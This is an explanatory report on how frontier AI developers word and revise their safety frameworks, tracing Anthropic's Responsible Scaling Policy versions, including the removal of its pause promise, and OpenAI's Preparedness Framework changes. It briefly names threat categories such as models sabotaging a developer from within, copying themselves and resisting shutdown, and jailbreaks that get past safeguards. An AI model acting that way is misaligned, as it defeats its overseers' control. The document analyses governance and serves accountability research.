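# How AI developers word their safety claims and change the wording over time

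## What is a safety claim, and what makes its wording strong or weak?

A safety claim is any public statement by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) about how safe a system is or what the developer will do to keep it safe. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make these claims in policies, test reports, marketing pages and contracts. They often rewrite the claims. For example, Anthropic issued nine versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

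Most of these claims are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn developers' risk practices into legal requirements. Where no law applies, outsiders have little except the published wording to hold a developer to, so changing a verb or shortening a list can change what the developer has committed to do. Wording is still a poor guide to danger, because a company can weaken a claim and keep testing its models exactly as before, or publish a strict claim and ignore it.

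### The documents and their readers

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Regulators, auditors and the public consult these frameworks to see what a developer has promised, as Zhu notes in *Silent Revision* (2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how they changed from version to version.

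A system card (some developers call it a model card) accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Researchers, outside evaluators, journalists and corporate customers with a risk department read system cards closely. A risk report covers more ground, because the developer uses it to argue how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish such reports online, with some redactions, and the company also aims to submit them to independent outside reviewers.

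According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Some developers now write a separate compliance framework to meet their duties under such laws. Anthropic deliberately keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the policy and deals with the statutory definitions in the compliance documents.

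Few customers open any of these. A buyer is more likely to see the product page, which the developer writes to sell the system. Every user also accepts the terms of use, though mostly lawyers read them. This contract largely sets out what the user may do and what the developer does not accept liability for.

### Promises, findings and assurances

Claims about the same model can differ in what would prove them wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) describes the company's framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate protections. This is a promise about conduct, which Anthropic would break by training or releasing such a model without the protections. An outsider checks it by watching what the company does.

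A company can report a finding about its model honestly and still be mistaken, so only evidence about the model can show whether the finding is true. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported in February, on the page where it logs changes to its policy, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", meaning a set level of ability to automate AI research. It added that it was finding the threshold harder to rule out with confidence.

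Some safety claims are general assurances. When governments and AI companies met in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic's head of global affairs spoke of working "to make sure our models are safe", and an OpenAI vice president spoke of ensuring that "AI is safe and benefits all of humanity". The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes both. Neither speaker named a harm, a degree of safety or a test, so nothing the companies did afterwards could plainly contradict these statements. An assurance of this kind can therefore stay the same for years while a company's more specific promises change.

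### How an if-then commitment works

Most of the important promises in a safety framework depend on a finding about what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the pattern that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. In his example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

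The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection. The "then" half is a set of safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. Karnofsky's fuller version adds that a developer that cannot yet put the safeguards in place should not release the model, or even store it. People who disagree about when such models will arrive can agree to this kind of commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model reaches the threshold.

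The weak point of such a claim is establishing whether a model has reached the capability threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers instead use easier tests, such as sets of questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails them is still far from the threshold. If a model passes, somebody still has to judge whether it has reached the threshold. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests show the model is getting close.

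By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists capability thresholds in nine of them. Nine developers set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### The ladder of obligation

The strength of a developer's commitment depends first on the verb. Zhu's codebook, a set of rules for comparing successive versions of a framework, sorts commitments into four levels. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and from excerpts METR collected.

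| Level | Words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | must, will, commit to, or a practice in the present tense | OpenAI: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until…" |
| Second | intend to, aim to, expect to | Anthropic: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" |
| Third | may, could, consider | Magic, a start-up that builds coding models: "we may implement techniques such as output safety classifiers" |
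| Weakest | recommend, encourage | Anthropic, in its recommendations to the whole industry: "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" |

Two of these rankings are debatable. Zhu ranks the present tense with "must" because companies use it in policy documents to state standing commitments, but a company lawyer might reply that "we test every model" only describes what the company does now. "Expect to" is arguably a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic follows the sentence in the table with a warning that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

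A single framework can contain claims of every strength. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments" and declines to commit unilaterally to the recommendations it makes for the industry. A reader therefore can't infer much about the rest of such a document from one strong or weak sentence.

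### Six ways a commitment can change

Zhu considered coding the verbs alone and decided against it, because changes of scope, actor and consequence make up most of the changes that matter. An invented commitment shows where else the force of a promise lies:

> Before we release any model, an outside laboratory will test it for dangerous skills, including biology, chemistry and hacking. If it scores above 40 per cent on any test, we will not release it until the laboratory confirms that our safeguards work. We will publish every result within 30 days.

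The commitment's scope is every model and the three named fields. Its threshold is a score of 40 per cent, though other commitments might use a date or an amount of computing power. The actor is the outside laboratory, which runs the tests and approves the safeguards. The word "will" determines the commitment's strength. The consequence of a high score is a delayed release, and the disclosure term requires every result to be disclosed within 30 days.

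Zhu calls a change material if it alters at least one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. New section numbers, corrected spelling and rewording that leaves the claim equally strong do not count. Some revisions strengthen a claim in one way and weaken it in another, as when a developer adds a fourth field of testing but drops the outside laboratory. Zhu records these as weakened and flags them as mixed. Under this strict rule, the count of weakened claims includes mixed revisions.

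### Lists and discretion

In a commitment, "including" binds a developer to the items that follow it and "such as" does not, though the two are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. A developer that promises tests for dangerous skills "including biology, chemistry and hacking" may test for more, but it has guaranteed those three. If the next version leaves out hacking, the developer has promised less than before. With "such as", the three are only examples of dangerous skills, and the developer can drop one without changing what it promised. Zhu bases the reading of "including" on a convention of legal interpretation, under which "include" introduces a list that may be longer than its named items.

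In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind commits to developing safeguards "which may include measures such as" further safety training, monitoring and several others. "May" makes the listed measures optional and "such as" makes them examples, so the company does not have to adopt any particular one.

Discretionary phrases can weaken a promise even when it uses the strongest verb. OpenAI's present-tense promise in the table firmly says "do not deploy", but it applies only until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". Unless the developer states a measure or names an outside judge, it decides for itself what is sufficient. (OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) Google DeepMind writes that an "appropriate governance function" approves its safety arguments before release,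 and that it may update them afterward "if deemed necessary". An outsider cannot tell from those phrases who decides.

Developers have a case for avoiding precise commitments. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that methods for assessing these risks are still new, and a numerical threshold that looks sensible one year may be useless the next. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concluded that vague commitments made it hard to determine whether developers had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that frameworks were fuller than before but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

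### One commitment, four revisions

Suppose the developer in the invented example revises its commitment four times. The first revision replaces "including" with "such as", which barely changes how the paragraph looks. Before this revision, an outsider could count the published results, and a missing hacking test meant the developer had broken its promise. Now the developer can release a model without that test and still comply with its commitment.

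Next, the developer drops the score, changing "if it scores above 40 per cent on any test" to "if the results indicate a substantial increase in risk". The developer may have a decent reason, for instance that the old test has become so easy that harmless models pass it. But a reader who sees a published score of 55 per cent can no longer work out whether the developer should have held the model back.

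In the third revision, the developer runs the tests instead of the laboratory, and it promises not to release a risky model "until we judge that risk to be sufficiently minimised". Under the previous wording, a journalist could have asked the laboratory whether it had approved the safeguards. Now no outside party can answer that question, and releasing the model cannot show that the developer broke its promise, because the release implies that the developer has judged the risk low enough.

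Last comes publication. "We will publish every result within 30 days" turns into "we may publish a summary of the results where appropriate", two levels down the ladder and with no deadline. An outsider cannot check what the tests found, or even that they took place. The commitment now reads:

> Before we release any model, we will test it for dangerous skills such as biology, chemistry and hacking. If the results indicate a substantial increase in risk, we will not release it until we judge that risk to be sufficiently minimised. We may publish a summary of the results where appropriate.

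The text still contains "we will test" and "we will not release", so a reader who skims for firm verbs would find it reassuring. Restoring the 40 per cent threshold alone would do little for an outsider who never sees a score. The developer may be running the same tests and holding back the same models as before, but the public can no longer tell.

### The Seoul commitments and the spread of frameworks

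The closest thing these documents have to a common standard is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and describe how it would keep risks below them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so.

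*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, mixes firm and loose wording much as the frameworks that followed do. "Commit not to" is the strongest kind of wording. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including once to qualify the duty to assess risks before and during training and once to qualify the use of results from outside evaluators. The companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value.

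The signatories expected to revise their approaches and pledged that a company that does so "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons", through public updates. A signatory that rewrites its framework without explaining the change falls short of that pledge, whether the new wording is stronger or weaker.

Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published texts, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks. The framework dates below come from Zhu's record of every public version.

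- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **December 2023 to May 2024:** OpenAI follows with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
- **June and July 2024:** Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic publish theirs.
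- **February 2025:** Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia publish within about two weeks of one another, around the summit in France. The xAI text is a draft. The total reaches twelve, where it still stood in Zhu's count of September 2026.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
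- **December 2026:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

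## How did Anthropic's promise to pause change between 2023 and 2026?

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did.

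The promise was clearest for current and near-term models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It had also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. The promise to pause therefore covered the most capable future models even though Anthropic had not settled which safeguards would let it start again.

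### Interim measures and missed requirements

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, changed what would happen if a model crossed a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and it could use interim measures until it met the full standard. Withdrawing the model or deleting its weights became the fallback if those measures fell short. In its changelog, Anthropic described the new version as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That description is defensible, since an interim measure that works as well as the full standard leaves nobody less safe. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an interim measure is good enough, while they can usually see whether a company has held back a release.

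Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint", which would instead lead Anthropic to test the model further and speed up its preparations.

Anthropic also disclosed on its policy page where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the tests could not establish the promised sixfold buffer between the current model and a dangerous one. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed no more than minimal risk to safety.

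The company then loosened two of the rules it had not met. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter cycle had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how quickly models would improve, because nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. Outsiders can still check whether the company keeps to the six-month interval, but an informal estimate gives them very little to check.

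### The security standard of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. These include a security standard that lists the kinds of attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic shortened that list in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The standard had made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's influence. Version 2.2 extended the exception to every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider". Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

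Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, publicly disagreed the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. He pointed out that a "sophisticated insider" was anyone with access to systems that process model weights, and that Anthropic had not said how many employees that covered. If it covered much of the technical staff, the change was large. Outside criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own insiders may struggle to keep out the hackers it still promises to stop.

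Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. It said the ASL-3 threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerned many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The threshold for automated AI research concerned a model sabotaging Anthropic from within, which required no theft. Greenblatt answered that a stolen model could spread widely whatever the thief's motive, and that a less careful developer could use one to speed up its own research. The same standard would also have to protect every later model until one reached the next threshold, by which time the weights would be far more valuable.

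Greenblatt also questioned the timing, suspecting that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, which would have put the company in breach of its policy until it changed the text. The suspicion remains unproved, and Greenblatt listed innocent explanations, including temporary measures too burdensome to keep up. Greenblatt also credited Anthropic with publishing the change and a redline, and thought other developers' policies were mostly worse. Anthropic has repeated its original explanation in every later changelog without adding anything about the timing.

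A company can honestly learn late that a requirement is stricter than the risk calls for. Critics then have eight days to respond and can't tell whether the correction is honest or just convenient. On wording alone, version 2.2 narrowed the scope of a commitment but kept the same verb.

### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It no longer included the unconditional promise to pause or the deletion of model weights as a last resort. Anthropic now lists its own plans in one column of a table and, in another, its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

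The columns differ most on AI that can automate research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better methods for finding jailbreaks. It "broadly" expects to lead the industry, but will not guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

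The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises about delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
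| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | It will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | None |

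The last row is not in the policy and covers the situation that the other three leave out. A promise to pause would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written that leading American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic decides whether a few months is a significant lead, because the clause depends on what the company believes. It concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

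### What version 3.0 put in

Anthropic added requirements to maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and to issue a risk report every three to six months. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering one merely because it can't meet it.

Anthropic has met several of its goals so far. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October it completed a harder goal, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined results of the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built the system and compared its results with theirs.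 Anthropic graded the result itself, though it had published the standard beforehand.

In each risk report, the company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It must also say so if it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the risk it adds looks small next to that from competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy.

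These are real additions, and several use "will". They bind Anthropic to explain its decisions. Version 1.0 had bound it to a particular decision.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued in a post published with the new version that the old policy had succeeded in some respects. It said that the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

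Anthropic had also hoped that capability thresholds would let it show governments clearly when a danger had arrived, but its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Meanwhile, the American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety rules.

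Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

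The argument about competitors is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same case when he told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals were racing ahead.

Two parts of this reasoning are hard to reconcile with the new text. Anthropic says a binding requirement forced it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, yet it expects goals it calls non-binding to exert the same pressure. And if it can't tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold, it will find it even harder to judge what competitors are about to build, as the clause on a significant lead requires. Anthropic also gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared but acknowledged "has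 not yet arisen", in which one developer has paused and reckless ones are ahead.

Anthropic's models were nonetheless getting close to the old thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automated research, but that finding had required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required a written case on the risk of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but would not in itself have required a pause.

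### The Pentagon dispute

That same week, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to lift its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The timing invited suspicion that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy under government pressure.

The timing is the main evidence for a link between the Pentagon dispute and the removal of the promise to pause. Anthropic did blame "an anti-regulatory political climate", but its complaint was about slow progress on safety legislation. The contents of version 3.0 are evidence against a link, because the dispute was over limits on how customers may use Claude, which the Responsible Scaling Policy expressly leaves to Anthropic's usage policy. Removing the promise gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for. Anthropic also dates its first roadmap goals to 19 February, five days before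 it published the new policy, so at least part of the rewrite was ready before the week of publication. However, the dispute had been building for longer than that, so the date does not show whether it influenced the people who approved the policy.

### How firm had the promise been?

From the first version, Anthropic committed to updating the policy regularly, and it says it always meant the policy to be "a living document". Greenblatt noted in 2025 that the policy also allowed Anthropic to go ahead despite a risk above its acceptable level if it judged that the reasons for proceeding were strong enough.

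The fair reading of the policy was that Anthropic would pause if it reached a threshold unprepared, unless it had first changed the policy or invoked the exit clause. Anthropic had nevertheless encouraged readers to see the pause as unbreakable. The summary at the front of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) makes a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without protections, but mentions neither the exit clause nor the company's power to amend the policy.

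A promise of that kind still has some value, because the company has to change it publicly. It offers less protection against a change made just before the promise would apply. Version 3.0 allows such a change. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it can publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day.

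### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated research; adds that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust |
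| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; refines the rules for risk updates on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Raises the threshold for automated research; limits who sees unredacted risk reports; requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction |

Anthropic restored the word "pausing" in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, after readers asked for clarity. In version 3.4 (2026), it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require it. "Consider" is a weaker commitment than "will". The company said the sentence only made explicit its existing freedom to pause, which any company has even without a policy.

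Version 3.3 raised the amount of help a model must be able to give to cross one threshold, but lowered how destructive the weapon must be. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new one, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. Zhu's method would flag this change as mixed.

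Version 3.4 narrowed the group of employees who can check the public risk reports against the full text. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the full text, and Anthropic counted on them to object if the public version left out too much. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see the full text, and the rest see a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the change.

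### Moving the threshold for automated research

The most consequential edits concerned AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 (2026) clarified that Anthropic had meant doubling the rate of progress itself.

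Under version 3.1, Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it observed or expected twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation could plausibly account for much of the difference.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

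Version 3.4 added the requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose that progress would by now have slowed to a threefold gain each year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the earlier ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because progress at the slower rate would take two years to reach a ninefold gain. The threshold could count as met under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because ninefold only equals the earlier record.

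Anthropic defends the change by saying that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI that merely offsets a slowdown may leave progress steady. The argument is reasonable, and the company set it out openly in the changelog. But the edit made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic was getting close to it. Another part of the wording also became stricter. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but by version 3.4 this had to seem "likely".

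Outside reviewers soon tested the new definition. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

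### Reaching the threshold without a promise to pause

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any current model had met it. Zinner found the statement in an amended prospectus but found no separate announcement on the company's policy page. The latest entry there was the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force.

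The determination triggered the plans in the company's own column, from security research to outside review of risk reports, but not an automatic pause. It also arguably met one of the two requirements of the clause on a significant lead, since Anthropic now expected to have a highly capable model. The other requirement was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei, its chief executive, had called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company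 would also wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The company paused nine months after removing its promise to do so. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary and hoped to "formalize" them over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October roadmap already included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. Until Anthropic writes such rules into its policy, it can end the delay at any time without breaking a commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that Anthropic would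 stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

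## How did OpenAI's safety wording change, and did it hold when tested?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Unlike Anthropic, it kept a written instruction to stop. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the top danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Much of the wording around that instruction became looser in 2025, and two events in 2026 tested the wording. In February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. In August, a model called Astra approached the top level for the first time.

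### From scores to judgements

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored a model's danger as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that deployment and further training had separate thresholds.

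Version 2 has only two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped the score after safeguards because it now considered re-running the danger tests on a protected model a "flawed approach". That criticism is sound, since a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still answer once somebody finds a jailbreak. But the old rule produced a score that readers could compare with a published limit. Now the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse that decision.

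OpenAI also stopped naming the staff who would do the work. Mowshowitz quotes the beta's promise that "a dedicated team", the Preparedness team, would run the tests and write the reports. Version 2 has no such promise. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for each type of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now hold the responsibility, which is compatible with version 2 whether or not the Preparedness team still exists.

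### Which dangers still count

The two versions also cover different dangers. OpenAI measures "Tracked Categories" against thresholds that trigger safeguards. It promises to study "Research Categories" further but sets no such thresholds for them.

| Danger | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only |
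| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that improves AI | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked separately |
| Long-range autonomy, and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research only |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

OpenAI cut back its commitments on persuasion more than those on any other risk. The beta framework rated a model's persuasion risk as critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would have had to stop developing such a model unless safeguards brought the risk down. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these includes a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

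OpenAI justified the removal with criteria it introduced in the same version. A tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "severe" only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Political manipulation could do great harm without meeting that definition, because its effects are spread out and hard to count. OpenAI argued that such risks mostly need society-wide solutions, which is a reasonable case for handling them differently. The change narrows the framework's scope, though the company announced it openly in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied version 2.

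### Steven Adler and the fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to an unannounced change. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for the particular misuse it was worried about. Such tests bring out more of a model's ability than clever prompting does, so they come closer to what a determined attacker could get from it.

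Under version 2, OpenAI tests a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. Version 2 also calls for fine-tuning in some cases, for example "if the weights will be released". That condition excludes most of OpenAI's leading models, which customers can use only through its own services. Testing a model that does not refuse is still demanding, but it may miss knowledge about growing a virus that the model would gain from extra training in virology. When OpenAI released a model's weights in August 2025, it first fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking to estimate the worst case, as version 2 calls for.

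Version 2 also has a footnote about fine-tuned models as products. If OpenAI has found that a model falls below the High threshold, a fine-tuned or compressed copy will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The framework still applies if OpenAI decides to let customers fine-tune an existing model and that makes the earlier safety reports out of date. The footnote saves OpenAI from repeating its work for every minor variant, but a developer may have little reason to suspect a gain in ability until it has tested for one.

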